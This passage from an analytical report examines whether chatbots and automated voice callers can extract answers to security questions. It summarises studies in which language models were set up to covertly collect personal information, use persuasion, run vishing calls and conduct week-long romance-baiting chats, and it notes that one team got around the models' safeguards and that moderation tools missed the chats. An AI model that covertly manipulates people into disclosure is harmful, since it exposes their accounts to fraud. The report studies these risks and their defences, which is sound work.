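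Credit-file questions are the least exposed to this added harm because the answers are always on record already, and many people could not state their exact car payment if a friendly stranger asked. The taxpayers and credit applicants who still face these questions are mainly at risk from stolen records, and that risk was already serious in 2015.

Answers to security questions about childhood and family vary more in how easily others can learn them. In Texas, researchers could work out millions of mothers' maiden names from public records, so an attacker would often not need to get them through conversation. Relatives and old friends know the name of a first pet or a childhood friend, but it may not appear in any database. In Schechter and colleagues' experiment, acquaintances had a 40% chance of naming a participant's pet, and strangers had a lower chance. Software that gets the name through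 small talk would give a stranger the same knowledge as an acquaintance.

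## Experiments in which a chatbot asks for personal information

How much harm elicitation adds depends on how many people would tell a friendly stranger something the stranger could not guess or look up. Two controlled experiments measured how much personal information people gave to chatbots that researchers had set up to collect it. Both experiments used models from 2024, and participants disclosed a great deal in each. Neither team tried to use the answers to get into an account.

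### A randomised test with 502 people

Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, randomly assigned 502 people to talk to one of 12 chatbots. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and gave each $4 for about 20 minutes. Most lived in the UK, elsewhere in Europe or the United States, and nearly all had used ChatGPT. At first, the researchers told participants only that the study was about their experience of talking to the chatbot. At the end, they explained its real purpose and let participants withdraw their data.

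The 12 chatbots combined three language models with four types of behavior. The benign type just chatted. The researchers set the other three, called direct, user-benefit and reciprocal, to collect personal information. The reciprocal type was the socially warm one. Participants chose their own topics, and 40 to 45 people talked to each chatbot.

Software then searched every conversation for 103 kinds of personal information, from names to credit card numbers, and counted what it found. One of the researchers also coded 60 conversations by hand, and the results agreed well with the software's, with a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for comparing chatbots, which was the purpose, but the count weights every item equally, so a hobby adds as much to the total as a national identity number.

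People told the benign chatbot almost nothing. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them. The warm chatbot collected less than those two but significantly more than the benign one. King's College London's press release *AI Chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* (2025) gives the largest difference as 12.5 times. Ratios like this become very large when the comparison group is close to zero, as it was here, where the benign chatbot rarely asked for anything personal. The experiment therefore shows mainly that people give a chatbot personal information when it asks for it.

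People using an ordinary chatbot for their own purposes may volunteer more than these participants did. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of how people use the service, found information about locations in 12.9% of conversational turns and about family or friends in 12.8%. People disclosed more often, and disclosed more kinds of information, as they kept using it. If the benign chatbot's near-zero result is partly due to participants being paid to make small talk for 20 minutes, the 12.5 figure exaggerates how much a malicious chatbot adds to disclosure.

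### Chatbots compared with a form

Criminals could already ask for personal details on a web page, so Zhan and colleagues also tested a form. They used it to invite 50 new participants to share details in return for a more personal chat, which never took place. They compared the results with those of two groups from the main experiment, both of which had talked to the largest model.

| | Voluntary form | User-benefit chatbot | Warm chatbot |
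|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 40 | 43 |
| Gave any personal information | 24% | 97.5% | 93% |
| Gave details beyond the form's fixed fields | 6% | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| Average share of the chatbot's personal questions answered | – | 84% | 88% |

The researchers summarise this as 24% for the form against more than 90% for malicious chatbots. But they had nine malicious chatbots and chose these two because they were the most successful at getting people to disclose. The form was also labelled optional and had a button for continuing without it. People talking to the chatbot were just as free to refuse, but had to do so in the middle of a conversation. And because a single hobby counted as disclosure, the figures are weak evidence of how many people would give up a fact that protects an account.

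Even so, these differences do not easily explain such a wide gap. The answers also differed in kind. Only three people wrote anything in the form's open field, and one mentioned liking country music. A participant who asked the warm chatbot about honeymoons described meeting their partner at 16 and said their own mother opposed the marriage. Many security questions ask about details of family and youth like these.

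### Which facts people gave

Age, hobbies and country came up most often in the main experiment, followed by gender, nationality and job title. People less often gave more sensitive facts, such as their income or health conditions. The researchers could not tell whether this was because people held back or the chatbots asked less.

Meta's Llama 3 70B, the largest model, obtained significantly more personal information than the smaller Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which did not differ significantly from each other. Mistral tended to stop asking for information after the first few exchanges. People who talked to Llama 3 70B were more likely to feel that it asked for too much personal data, and some complained that it asked several questions at once. But they did not see it as a greater privacy risk or trust it less.

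The smaller models still collected a lot of personal information. Each takes up less than 20 gigabytes, and Zhan and colleagues note that some models of this kind can run on a phone. A criminal could therefore run one without a large company's servers or permission.

### False answers

A false answer is useless to an impostor unless the account owner gave the same false answer to the bank. After the chat, participants who had talked to the direct and user-benefit chatbots were significantly more likely to say they had made something up than those who had talked to the warm or benign ones. Some had told the chatbot that a name was invented, or had given an age range instead of an age.

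Zhan and colleagues checked these admissions against Prolific's records of its members. They sampled 70 people who said they had lied and 70 who said they had not, then looked for anyone who had mentioned a detail that Prolific had on record, such as age or country of residence.

| What participants said | Cases that could be checked | Consistent with what they said |
|---|---|---|
| Gave false information | 41 | 40 |
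| Gave true information | 20 | 17 |

Of the 40 people confirmed to have lied, 16 had talked to the direct chatbot, 17 to the user-benefit chatbot, four to the warm one and three to the benign one. The check covers only a few basic facts and not, for example, the name of a first pet, which Prolific doesn't record. It also can't show the overall share of false answers, because the researchers picked people according to what they had admitted. It does support the ranking of the chatbots, since people who said they had lied nearly always had.

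The warm chatbot's advantage was that people told it the truth. Participants trusted it as much as the benign chatbot and found its questions just as relevant. Users objected to questions in 33.6% of conversations with the direct chatbot and 19% of those with the user-benefit chatbot, and one user said it felt like being interrogated. Nobody reported discomfort with the warm chatbot, although a few people found its manner artificial, and one told the chatbot it did not need the information because it was "just an AI".

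King's College London calls the warm chatbot the most effective, even though it collected fewer facts than the other two malicious versions. Those versions might be more useful to someone building marketing profiles. But an impostor facing a security question needs one correct answer and would do better with the warm chatbot, whose users are also less likely to become suspicious and warn their bank.

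### Asking for a particular kind of fact

An impostor needs the answer to the question a particular organisation asks, whereas Zhan and colleagues let their chatbots collect whatever came up. In *Power of Words*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested whether a chatbot could get a specified kind of information while helping someone with something else. They recruited 84 adults through WeChat groups in November 2024 and paid them 90 yuan each. The average age was 23.7, and 50 of the 84 had a background in engineering or technology. Each person held nine conversations in Chinese about study, work or everyday life.

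The chatbots obtained at least one piece of the targeted kind of information in 61.7% of conversations when they used persuasive strategies and in 20.2% when they did not. Both versions had the same hidden goal and the same instructions to avoid suspicion, so the difference measures only the effect of the persuasive strategies.

How much persuasion added is less certain than the headline increase of 205% implies. Zhang and colleagues also report 32.7% for the comparison chatbot and between 46.2% and 73.3% for the six persuasive versions. Those six average about 57%, which would be less than double the comparison figure, whereas a 205% increase would be about triple. The design had 14 combinations of chatbot and goal, so if the researchers divided people evenly, only about six used each one. With groups that small, a couple of unusually talkative people could change a result substantially.

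Success also depended on the kind of information.

| Kind of information | Obtained when the chatbot targeted it | Obtained when the chatbot had no particular target |
|---|---|---|
| Lifestyle and behaviour | 98% | 89% |
| Tracking | 66% | 19% |
| Financial | 60% | 18% |
| Medical and health | 55% | 20% |
| Social and economic | 53% | 42% |
| Authenticating | 44% | 0% |

The last row seems most relevant to account recovery. The chatbot obtained authenticating information in 43.7% of conversations when it aimed for it, and in none when it had no particular target. But Zhang and colleagues took their six kinds of information from earlier research on personal data and do not list what belongs in each. Authenticating information could mean passwords, account names, identity numbers, answers to security questions or some mixture of these, and the risk to an account would be very different in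 each case.

In one reported conversation, a student revising for exams gave the chatbot a phone number. In another, a participant refused to hand over a work password because company policy forbade it. Disclosing a phone number matters because phishers who answered Google's question about an account's registered number usually got it right.

The researchers counted the items of information participants gave but, to protect their anonymity, did not check them against their real details. Participants said afterwards that the information was genuine, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some may have made things up. Some of Zhan's participants gave false information when a chatbot seemed too inquisitive.

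Conversations about everyday life produced 0.54 targeted facts each, compared with 0.76 for work and 0.89 for study. Zhang and colleagues suggest that study and work lead more naturally to subjects such as money and achievements. Pets and home towns might come up more easily in everyday talk, but the researchers did not report separate results for them.

Participants did not rate the most successful version as significantly less trustworthy or satisfying than the comparison chatbot. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the manipulation went unnoticed. This evidence is fairly weak, because the study had too few participants to detect a small difference and the comparison chatbot was also covertly collecting information. Participants' comments are more persuasive. One thought the chatbot was asking for details so that it could help better, and another found it hard to refuse because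 it seemed so enthusiastic.

The researchers also report that results barely changed when they swapped a large model for a small one. But the small models only did background work, such as judging the user's state of mind, while GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, wrote every reply that participants read. The finding therefore does not show that a small model could hold these conversations by itself. Zhan's experiment is better evidence on that question, and in it the larger model collected more personal information.

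### What people say they would withhold

Chatbot users appear more cautious in surveys. In *From Awareness to Practice* (2026), Gumusel, Yan and Otenen asked 267 users in the United States which kinds of information they were most hesitant to share with a chatbot. The participants were younger and better educated than the general population.

| Type of information | Share of users who named it |
|---|---|
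| Credit card number | 94.8% |
| Social Security number | 91.4% |
| Phone number | 82.8% |
| Postal address | 80.5% |
| Medical information | 70.0% |
| Favourite family member | 35.3% |
| Favourite teacher | 27.8% |
| Favourite pet | 18.0% |
| Favourite city | 12.8% |
| Favourite film | 8.3% |

In places, Gumusel and colleagues describe the lower figures as the percentage of people willing to share these facts, but the questionnaire asked about hesitance. Only 18% named a favourite pet among the things they were most reluctant to discuss. The questionnaire asked about favourites and identifiers separately, and 59.4% of people ticked "none of them" for the favourites. Leaving a box blank does not prove that someone would answer, but far fewer people reported reluctance to discuss a pet than a Social Security number.

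This is awkward for security questions, because the facts people guard most closely are mainly identifiers, which the questions rarely ask for.

Zufferey, Gaballah and colleagues (2025), in *'AI is from the devil.' Behaviors and Concerns Toward Personal Data Sharing*, found a similar division in a survey of 422 people, some of whom did not use chatbots. Chatbot users said they rarely shared personal identifiers or account credentials but often shared information about their lifestyle, health, standard of living and opinions.

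People's behaviour in the experiments only partly matched these survey answers. Zhan's participants seldom gave sensitive details, as the surveys would predict, and Zhang and colleagues note that the earlier study had little success obtaining phone numbers or account details. But about 61% of the people in Gumusel's survey said they were uncomfortable sharing any personal information with chatbots, while nearly everyone in the groups that Zhan compared with the form shared some. Zhan and colleagues found the same contradiction in their own experiment, where people complained that a chatbot asked for too much but answered it anyway. Researchers call this gap between stated concern and behaviour the privacy paradox.

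Zhang's figure for authenticating information conflicts more directly with the surveys, in which people say they protect their credentials. The category may include less sensitive facts than passwords, or the young Chinese participants in this university study may have been less guarded than the people surveyed. The published results are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

### From a disclosed fact to an open account

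The most frequently disclosed facts would not answer many security questions. Few organisations ask for a customer's hobbies or nationality, and knowing someone's age does not reveal their date of birth. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (2024), a study of sign-in rules at universities, lists the model of a first car, a grandmother's maiden name and a favourite winter sport as typical subjects of security questions.

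Some of the other disclosures were closer to answers to security questions. Place of birth and city were among the 30 kinds of information that Zhan's participants gave most often, and city of birth was one of the two security questions whose answers Google's users remembered best. One participant discussing siblings mentioned names, occupations and childhood memories. Many security questions concern relatives, so people can also give away answers that protect someone else's account. However, Zhan and colleagues built their 103 categories from privacy laws and official guidance on personal data, and did not report how many disclosures would have matched a real security question.

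No published study appears to have taken an answer that a chatbot obtained and tried it on an account recovery system, even a simulated one. Zhang and colleagues say that they stopped short of any follow-up attack for ethical reasons. Several things would have to go right for the attacker between the conversation and the account:

- The owner has to talk to the chatbot.
- The conversation has to produce the fact that the organisation asks for.
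- The owner has to tell the truth, and the answer has to match what she stored, possibly years earlier.
- The attacker has to know whose account it is and where she holds it.
- The organisation has to accept the answer without a further check, such as a code sent to her phone.

The experiments measured parts of the second and third steps. Forgetting also limits how many correct answers a chatbot could collect, since even in Google's more favourable measurements only 60% to 78% of owners could give the stored answer. If people answered a chatbot's question about a first pet as readily as Zhan's participants answered the warm chatbot's questions, 88% of the time, and always honestly, the chatbot would get a correct answer from between 53% (0.88 × 0.60) and 69% (0.88 × 0.78) of the people who talked to it.

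Those figures combine very different groups of people and are best treated as a rough upper limit, because they leave out people who never talk to the chatbot and organisations that ask for further proof of identity. The phishers in Google's study did try their answers on real accounts and were right only 22% of the time, though a chatbot's patient questioning might get more correct answers than a fake website.

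Paying volunteers probably inflated the experimental results. Participants had agreed to chat and had a reason to carry on, whereas a stranger approached online can ignore the message. Zhan and colleagues also excluded 30 of the 600 people who completed the survey because they had hardly interacted with the chatbot. Outside a laboratory, people like that would be the ones who avoided giving away their information. Neither study measured how many people would start a conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

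Consent may have had a similar effect. People who have read a university's information sheet expect the university to look after their data, and Zhan and colleagues accept that trust in the researchers may have spread to the chatbots. They doubt that this undermines their results, because many participants lied to the chatbot even about facts that Prolific already had on file. That is a reasonable argument that participants behaved naturally, but it does not show that they would be as open with a chatbot from an unknown company.

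Zhang and colleagues argue that their results are more likely to be too low than too high, since students with technical backgrounds should be harder to manipulate than the general public, but they tested no one else. Younger people may, however, be more used to confiding in software, in which case older bank customers would disclose less. Disclosure varied widely within the study, with the lowest rate at 12.9% of the highest. Either way, an attacker who talks to thousands of people can skip those who disclose little.

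Chatbots might also collect more personal information now because more capable models have replaced all of those that the two teams used, and the most capable model in Zhan's experiment collected the most. But two more years of experience may have made users more careful, or more trusting, and nobody has repeated either experiment with the same design and a current model. Both studies used typed conversations that lasted minutes, so they cannot show what happens over several days or in automated phone calls.

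### Proposed defences and the few that researchers have tested

Both teams recommend warning users when a chatbot asks for information it does not need. Zhan and colleagues also suggest software that recognises personal information and stops people from sending it, and Zhang and colleagues suggest replacing identifying details before a message leaves the user's device. Neither team tested these ideas. Because users have limited time and attention, Zhan and colleagues do not want to leave protection to them and would prefer that companies hosting other people's chatbots audit those chatbots.

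A warning built into a chatbot's website does not protect users if a criminal runs the site, so the warning would have to come from the browser, the phone or the company hosting the chatbot. Audits can cover chatbots offered through a large platform but miss a small model running on the criminal's own computer. The models' own safeguards did not prevent either experiment. Zhan's team found ways around them, and Zhang's team saw no sign that the models or their providers had intervened.

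*Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes a small trial of a panel that pointed out sensitive details in what people typed. The participants were computer science students who did not know at first that the study was about privacy. They disguised the details that the panel flagged but made little effort to protect the rest. The panel would therefore help protect security answers only if it flagged a pet's name or a childhood street. Most privacy tools look for the identifiers that people already guard. Gumusel and colleagues argue that protection should also cover seemingly harmless preferences. Tools are most likely to miss security answers among these preferences.

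*Disclose with Care* (2026) tested privacy controls on 188 people interviewed by a chatbot about using AI in job interviews. Participants disclosed less personal information when AI helped them edit the transcript. This editing is useful when the organisation running the interview is honest and keeps only the edited version. It would not prevent elicitation by a malicious operator, who would already have the original.

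Warnings may also lose their effect over time. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which presents tools for spotting manipulative chatbots, cites earlier research showing that people stop noticing repeated warnings, though varying their appearance can slow this. It also cites evidence that knowing about a danger is not enough if people lack the motivation or ability to act on it. A tool that flagged every mention of a pet or home town would interrupt many harmless conversations, and users would soon learn to dismiss its warnings.

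## Experiments with automated phone calls and week-long conversations

Two other trials went beyond short typed chats. Researchers at the University of Lisbon tested software that makes phone calls, and another team kept text conversations going for a week. Neither team asked participants for facts that protect their own accounts, so the trials are better evidence of whether people do what an automated stranger asks than of how often they give away security answers.

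### Automated calls to a made-up company

In *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tested automated vishing, or phishing by voice call, on 240 people recruited through Prolific. They paid participants £12 an hour to play the secretary of a fictitious company. Each participant received invented information about the company, some of it public and some sensitive, and took three calls. Two of the callers asked only for public information. The other tried to obtain one sensitive item: the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's Social Security number. Participants did not know that all the callers were software.

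The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. They told the first group only to be professional. They told the second that secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers, and gave the third examples of what to protect, such as passwords and direct phone numbers. The fourth group also learned from a video that criminals had already targeted the company by phone.

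| Instructions | Gave the phone number | Gave the Social Security number | Gave the password | Gave the item, all 60 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 90% | 70% | 70% | 77% |
| General warning | 85% | 50% | 40% | 58% |
| Warning with examples | 40% | 40% | 35% | 38% |
| Examples and news of past attacks | 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% |

Overall, 124 of the 240 participants (52%) disclosed the item. Warnings more than halved the rate, but the 33% is a rough estimate from a group of 60, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 46%.

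The general warning worked much better for passwords than for the phone number. Disclosure of the phone number fell sharply only after the instructions listed it among the things to protect. Each percentage comes from just 20 people, but a plausible explanation is that people know a password is secret, whereas a secretary may see giving out a phone number as part of the job.

Answers to security questions are more like the phone number in this respect. In the survey by Gumusel and colleagues, few people were reluctant to tell a chatbot about a favourite pet. A bank's warning to protect "sensitive information" may therefore achieve little unless it mentions pets, schools and relatives, though nobody has tested such a warning.

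News of past attacks added little, since 20 people disclosed the item with it and 23 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants received their warnings shortly before the call, whereas a bank customer may have read the bank's advice months earlier, so warnings might work less well in practice.

Of the 116 participants who did not disclose the information, 48 put the caller off without refusing, for example by suggesting a colleague or asking for an email, and the software hung up. Putting a caller off may be easier than a flat refusal for people who dislike being rude.

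### What a role-play can show

The participants had nothing to lose by disclosing the secrets, because the secrets were invented and their role was to help callers. One participant who gave out the chief executive's number said afterwards that their real employer, an IT company, never did so. Role-play probably raised the disclosure rate among people like this, who would have been more careful in their own jobs.

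Other features of the trial could have raised or lowered the rate. The researchers recruited only Prolific members who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, and they may have been more alert to tricks. The researchers also excluded 20 people who let an answering machine take the call, so the results describe people who pick up and stay on the line. Many people do not answer calls from unknown numbers.

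The comparison between groups is more reliable than the rates themselves because all four groups played the same role with the same invented secrets. The researchers ran the groups one after another and did not assign people to them at random, which weakens the comparison, but a fall from 77% to 33% is too large to be explained by a slightly different mix of volunteers.

Figueiredo and colleagues found no significant difference by age, education or gender, and concluded that people of all kinds are vulnerable. The trial cannot support that conclusion for older people, because participants were 37 on average and only two of the 240 were over 65.

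### The published cost of a successful call

*Sounds Vishy* gives the cost of each successful call as $0.50 to $1.16 in its results section, depending on how strongly the researchers had warned participants, but as $0.38 to $1.13 in its conclusion. The preprint, *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), contains the same discrepancy.

The range in the results section fits the data. An average attempt cost 38.5 cents, and dividing that by the success rates of 77% and 33% gives $0.50 and $1.16 per successful attempt. The lower figure in the conclusion is roughly the average cost of one attempt, successful or not.

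Neither range includes the cost of building the system, calling people who don't answer, or turning the information into money. Warnings help mainly because fewer people disclose anything. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that warnings could also deter criminals by raising the cost of each success by up to 2.3 times, but the increase is only 66 cents, which is trivial if the information opens a bank account.

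### Recognising a synthetic voice

After learning that the callers were software, 82% of the Lisbon participants (197 people) said they had suspected it immediately or within a few exchanges. Some may have thought so only in hindsight. If they remembered correctly, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed the item did so despite suspecting early on that they were talking to a machine.

Companies also use automated callers, so someone who recognises a synthetic voice still has to decide whether the request is legitimate.

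Listeners may also find synthetic voices hard to recognise. For *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short recordings of scam calls to 22 people in the United States. Software produced half of the recordings, and two American men read the same scripts for the other half. Listeners labelled only 37.5% of the recordings correctly.

Bhatti and colleagues describe this result as worse than random guessing, but they counted "uncertain" answers as wrong. A listener who chose "uncertain" a quarter of the time and guessed otherwise would average exactly 37.5%. The result therefore shows that people could not tell the voices apart, as the researchers' separate analysis of sensitivity also found. It does not show that synthetic voices sounded more human than real ones.

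Listeners' most common answer was wrong for six of the eight synthetic recordings and five of the eight human ones. They took pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human, although the researchers had scripted pauses and filler words for both kinds of voice. They were often confident when wrong, and those with cybersecurity training did little better than the rest.

The recordings lasted 10 to 15 seconds and involved only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, so a different set might have been easier to tell apart. Short recordings also leave out the clues that a live conversation provides. Many of the Lisbon participants noticed that the software paused too long before replying, and some complained that it interrupted them. Even so, telling bank customers to listen for a robotic voice is poor advice, because they may miss it, or notice it and answer anyway.

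### Newer voices and a larger trial

The Lisbon system used GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in late 2023, and companies have since released much better models. The system also had trouble when people spelled out a password one character at a time, and some attempts failed as a result. *Sounds Vishy* notes that newer models can hold spoken conversations in real time, which should reduce the delays.

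*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer voice systems on 4,100 American adults. Participants heard a recorded scam call or read a transcript, then said whether they would do what the caller asked. Some synthetic voices, most notably one made by the company Sesame, received ratings close to or slightly above those of human voices.

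Across five types of scam, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply. The share reached 36% for a call that appeared to come from a relative in distress. Generic calls about account support, which most resemble account recovery, were among the least persuasive.

These rates are well below those in Lisbon. The Lisbon rates are probably too high, because participants were playing a helpful employee with invented secrets. The American rates are probably too low, because participants were judging a recording with nobody pressing them for a reply, and people who chat with software often disclose more than they say they would. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many bank customers would answer a real caller.

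More realistic voices would probably have raised the Lisbon rates somewhat. Participants who rated the voice as more realistic were more likely to have disclosed the information, but the correlation was only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect relationship. They also rated the voice after the call, so some may have rated it higher because it had fooled them. Heiding and colleagues found that persuasiveness predicted compliance best, which suggests that a more persuasive model would matter more than a more realistic voice.

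Figueiredo and colleagues also hired a professional ethical hacker, someone who tests security by imitating criminals, to make the same kind of call. The hacker obtained the Social Security number from 50% of 20 strongly warned participants, compared with 40% for the software. The difference was not statistically significant, but the samples were too small to show that the two were equal. The hacker's true rate could have been anywhere from about 20 percentage points lower than the software's to about 40 points higher.

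If human and AI callers were roughly equal, the main change is in cost. Heiding and colleagues estimate that human callers on American wages would lose money on vishing, while several of the AI systems would make a profit. But many fraud call centres operate where wages are much lower, and scam workers told another research team that forced labour was still cheaper than AI.

### A week of text messages

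In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied romance-baiting, in which criminals spend weeks building a friendship or romance before steering the victim into a fake investment. They asked 22 people to text two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. Participants believed that both partners were people, but one was an AI system.

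On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless phone app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

With so few participants, the 95% confidence intervals for the installation rates are roughly 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human partners. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant. Each participant talked to both partners, which makes the comparison more precise than one between separate groups, but the evidence is still borderline. A standard exact test for paired answers is significant at the 5% level only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI's.

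The two requests also differed, since the AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, so some participants may have found the first more useful. Another ten people started the study but dropped out, mostly because of the time it took or a lack of interest. If all ten had stayed and refused both requests, the rates would have been about 31% and 13%.

The evidence on trust is stronger. Participants trusted the AI more overall (p = 0.007; a gap this large would be rare if there were no real difference). The gap was clearest for emotional trust, while the difference in how reliable the partners seemed was not statistically significant. Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, which one described as "a very good listener".

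The human partners were weaker competition than real criminals. They were recruited from a university, had six hours of training and took part as a regular work duty, while professional scammers have months of practice and much stronger reasons to succeed. The result shows that software can win more trust than lightly trained people, but not that it would outdo an experienced fraudster.

The trial provides some evidence that people stay interested in an automated companion beyond the first few days, as most of those who finished did. However, the researchers required them to keep chatting, and the least interested may have left. The trial does not show whether people also reveal more about themselves, because the researchers did not count the personal facts that participants disclosed. Installing an app also differs from mentioning a childhood street, which people may not experience as a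 decision.

Some participants briefly suspected the AI, but nearly all of them accepted its explanations. When the researchers revealed that one partner was software, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to hindsight. The question was also easier by then because participants only had to choose which of two partners seemed less human, while someone chatting with a stranger has no reason to ask whether the other person is human.

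The researchers also tested whether moderation tools, which scan messages for harmful content, could detect such conversations. They ran 250 AI-written, week-long romance-baiting chats through tools from OpenAI, Google and Meta. OpenAI's tool flagged the most, at 18.8%, but every flag from all three was a mistake, such as treating a friendly joke as harassment. Meta's tool flagged 97.6% of a set of tax scams, in which the caller makes threats. Friendly conversation about someone's life contains nothing for these tools to detect, so they are unlikely to flag a question about a first pet.

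## Pretexting cases from 2006 to 2026

The researchers in the Lisbon trial invented the secrets, so nobody lost anything. Impostors have also used false identities and cover stories to get into real accounts, and courts, companies or the police have described a few of these cases in some detail.

Six of these cases are spread over twenty years. In some, an organisation asked for personal facts and an impostor supplied them. In others, staff reportedly asked nothing, or an employee gave a caller a password that no security question protected. Software that gets people to reveal personal facts would help a criminal only in the first kind of case.

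### Answers that anyone could look up

On 16 September 2008, David Kernell, a 20-year-old economics student in Tennessee, took over the personal Yahoo email account of Sarah Palin, then governor of Alaska and the Republican candidate for US vice-president. Yahoo let anyone who answered a set of questions choose a new password. Kernell gave Palin's birth date and ZIP code, as SC Media reported, and the place where she had met her husband. According to Midpage's *United States v. Kernell* (2012), a digest of his appeal, he answered the questions with publicly available information.

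Yahoo's software accepted Kernell's answers because they matched the correct ones, so he did not have to persuade anyone. Stricter procedures or better-trained staff would have made no difference, because the check worked as Yahoo had designed it.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tennessee Man Sentenced for Illegally Accessing Former Governor Sarah Palin’s E-Mail Account* reports that Kernell read Palin's messages and posted screenshots of them on a public website. He also posted the new password, which let other people into the account. When he learned that the FBI might investigate, he started deleting records.

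In April 2010, a jury convicted Kernell of obstruction of justice for the deletions, but only of a misdemeanour for the break-in. It acquitted him of wire fraud and could not agree on identity theft. The judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. Kernell appealed against the obstruction conviction, arguing that the law was too vague, but the appeal court upheld it, according to Justia's *United States v. Kernell* (2012).

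Webmail companies kept using security questions after the prosecution. In 2018, Google was still asking them of some people who had lost access to their accounts.

### Phone records and the last four digits

Two years before the Palin break-in, the computer maker Hewlett-Packard was trying to find out who was leaking its boardroom discussions to the press. Private investigators working for the company called phone companies and impersonated journalists and HP directors to get their call records, according to the criminal complaint described in the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *State files charges in HP private investigation case* (2006). Such records list the numbers a person called and when, which can be enough to identify a reporter's source.

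The phone companies did check callers' identities. In an August 2006 letter, AT&T told one director, Tom Perkins, that it had accepted the last four digits of his Social Security number as identification from the impostor. A Social Security number is poor proof of identity because employers, banks, insurers and tax preparers all keep copies, so AT&T was in effect checking whether the caller had access to any one of those files.

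The affair became public in September 2006. The company's chairwoman, Patricia Dunn, resigned, and California's attorney general charged her and four others with four felonies each. HP settled the state's civil claims that December for $14.5 million, of which $13.5 million went into a fund for prosecuting privacy crimes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *HP to pay $14.5 million settlement in ‘pretexting’ scandal* (2006). Datamation reported that HP also agreed to write a code of conduct for its outside investigators.

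The state had less success with the criminal case. Parloff (2006), in *H-P charges beset with hurdles*, warned that an odd detail of the case could make the computer-crime charge hard to prove. Parloff (2007), in *HP charges dismissed*, reported that a judge dismissed all the charges against Dunn in March 2007, ending the felony prosecution of her and three others. The fifth defendant, a private investigator, had already pleaded guilty to federal charges.

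### US law and the carrier rules

Prosecutors had difficulty partly because no federal statute dealt specifically with pretexting for phone records. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covered only financial information. Congress filled the gap with the Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act of 2006, which became law in January 2007. Anyone who obtains confidential phone records by deceiving a phone company can go to prison for up to ten years, and the Act restricts buying and selling such records. The HP affair was only one reason for the Act. The House of Representatives had approved the bill in April 2006, when websites were openly selling people's call records, months before the affair became public.

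In April 2007 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, adopted rules on how they must check callers to guard against impostors. A carrier may discuss a customer's call records by phone only if the caller gives a password. Otherwise, it must send the records to the address on file or call the customer back at the number on file. The only exception is for callers who can already identify the call they are asking about.

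The carrier may not use "readily available biographical information" to set up the password or replace a forgotten one. The FCC's examples include a Social Security number or its last four digits, a mother's maiden name, a home address and a date of birth. Carriers must also notify customers immediately when someone changes the password or the address on the account, which gives the real customer a chance to object.

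These rules amounted to a partial ban on KBA, eight years before criminals misused the IRS's Get Transcript service. The ban protected only phone records and did not apply to banks, email providers or shops. It also did not clearly rule out stored questions about things other than life history, such as a favourite food, although the answers are easy to guess.

### Four digits that Amazon displayed and Apple trusted

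On 3 August 2012, someone called Apple's support line claiming to be Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*. The caller could not answer the security questions on Honan's Apple account, but the support agent issued a temporary password anyway because the caller knew Honan's billing address and the last four digits of his credit card.

Honan's address was public, and the hackers got the four card digits from his Amazon account, which they had entered by deceiving Amazon's support staff. Honan (2012) points out in *How Apple and Amazon Security Flaws Led to My Epic Hacking* that Amazon considered those digits harmless enough to display, while Apple considered them secret enough to prove identity. Neither decision looks reckless by itself, but nobody was responsible for comparing the two policies. Showing four digits helps customers tell their cards apart, and a company that never displayed them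 might assume that only the cardholder knew them.

Within about half an hour of the call, the hackers had taken over Honan's Google and Twitter accounts and remotely erased his phone, tablet and laptop. They posted racist and homophobic messages in his name. One of them later told him that they had only wanted his three-letter Twitter name and had wiped the laptop to stop him getting back in. In an interview that Alabama Public Radio (2012) published six days after the attack, Honan said he had recovered his Google account but not a year and a half of photographs of his daughter.

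Apple said that its staff had not fully followed its policies. Honan doubted this, because Apple's support line had twice told him that it needed only an address and four digits, and his colleagues at *Wired* got into another account the same way. If he was right, the policy itself was flawed, and following it more closely would not have fixed the problem.

The impostor could not answer Honan's security questions but got in because Apple offered another way to verify callers who failed them. When Honan himself rang for help, the agent misheard his name and opened a stranger's account. He could not answer that account's questions, so the agent asked for the address and card digits instead. Organisations have good reason to offer such an alternative because many genuine owners forget their answers, but an impostor who does not know the answers sounds the same to an agent as an owner who has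 forgotten them.

*Wired* reported within days that Amazon had stopped letting callers change account settings by phone and that Apple had suspended password resets by phone.

### Staff who reportedly made no check

By 2023, criminals were using the same approach on employees' accounts. Employees who cannot sign in call their company's help desk, which many companies pay a contractor to run. The IT services company Cognizant had run the help desk for Clorox, a consumer goods maker, since 2013. Intruders got into Clorox's network in August 2023, and Clorox sued Cognizant in a California court in July 2025.

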